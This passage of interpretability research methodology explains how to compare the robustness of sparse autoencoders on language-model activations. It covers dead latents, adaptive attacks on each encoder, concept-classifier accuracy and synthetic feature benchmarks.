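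Matching SAEs by width is not enough if many latents are dead, because an SAE with half of its 65,000 latents dead is effectively narrower. Comparisons should report the share of live latents and compute average stability over only those, preferably within groups that fire about equally often. The SAEs must also have similar explained variance, or the elastic net's large losses of it on Llama could be mistaken for robustness.

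The attack must target the SAE it is testing. Reusing shifts that worked on the baseline will overstate the robustness of any new SAE whose encoder rows point in other directions. The attacker should search again with full knowledge of the new encoder, follow gradients of the scores instead of the zeroed latents, and have the same limit for both SAEs, whether that is a number of replaced tokens or a length relative to the typical activation. If the new SAE resists a short search, the attacker should try a longer one, since the model that Elimadi trained against one-step attacks resisted only those.

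Latents don't match between two dictionaries, so the same latent can't be attacked in both. With labelled concepts, one can instead pick the best single latent for each concept in each SAE, fix the classifier's cutoff on clean text, and measure its accuracy on clean, reworded and attacked texts. A broad latent would give false positives on texts without the concept, and a fragile one would miss texts that contain it. The clean texts should include a realistic number of negatives, so that the broad latent in the table above couldn't score best. Telling a real gain from chance would take at least three training seeds for each method.

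Synthetic activations allow a stricter test because the experimenter knows which features an attack adds. On real text, a latent that changes under attack may be responding correctly to something the attack added. Chanin's benchmark builds each activation from 16,384 known directions and already checks whether latents fire exactly when their features are present. Someone could add a shift that contains no feature, or one that adds a known feature, and see which latents respond.
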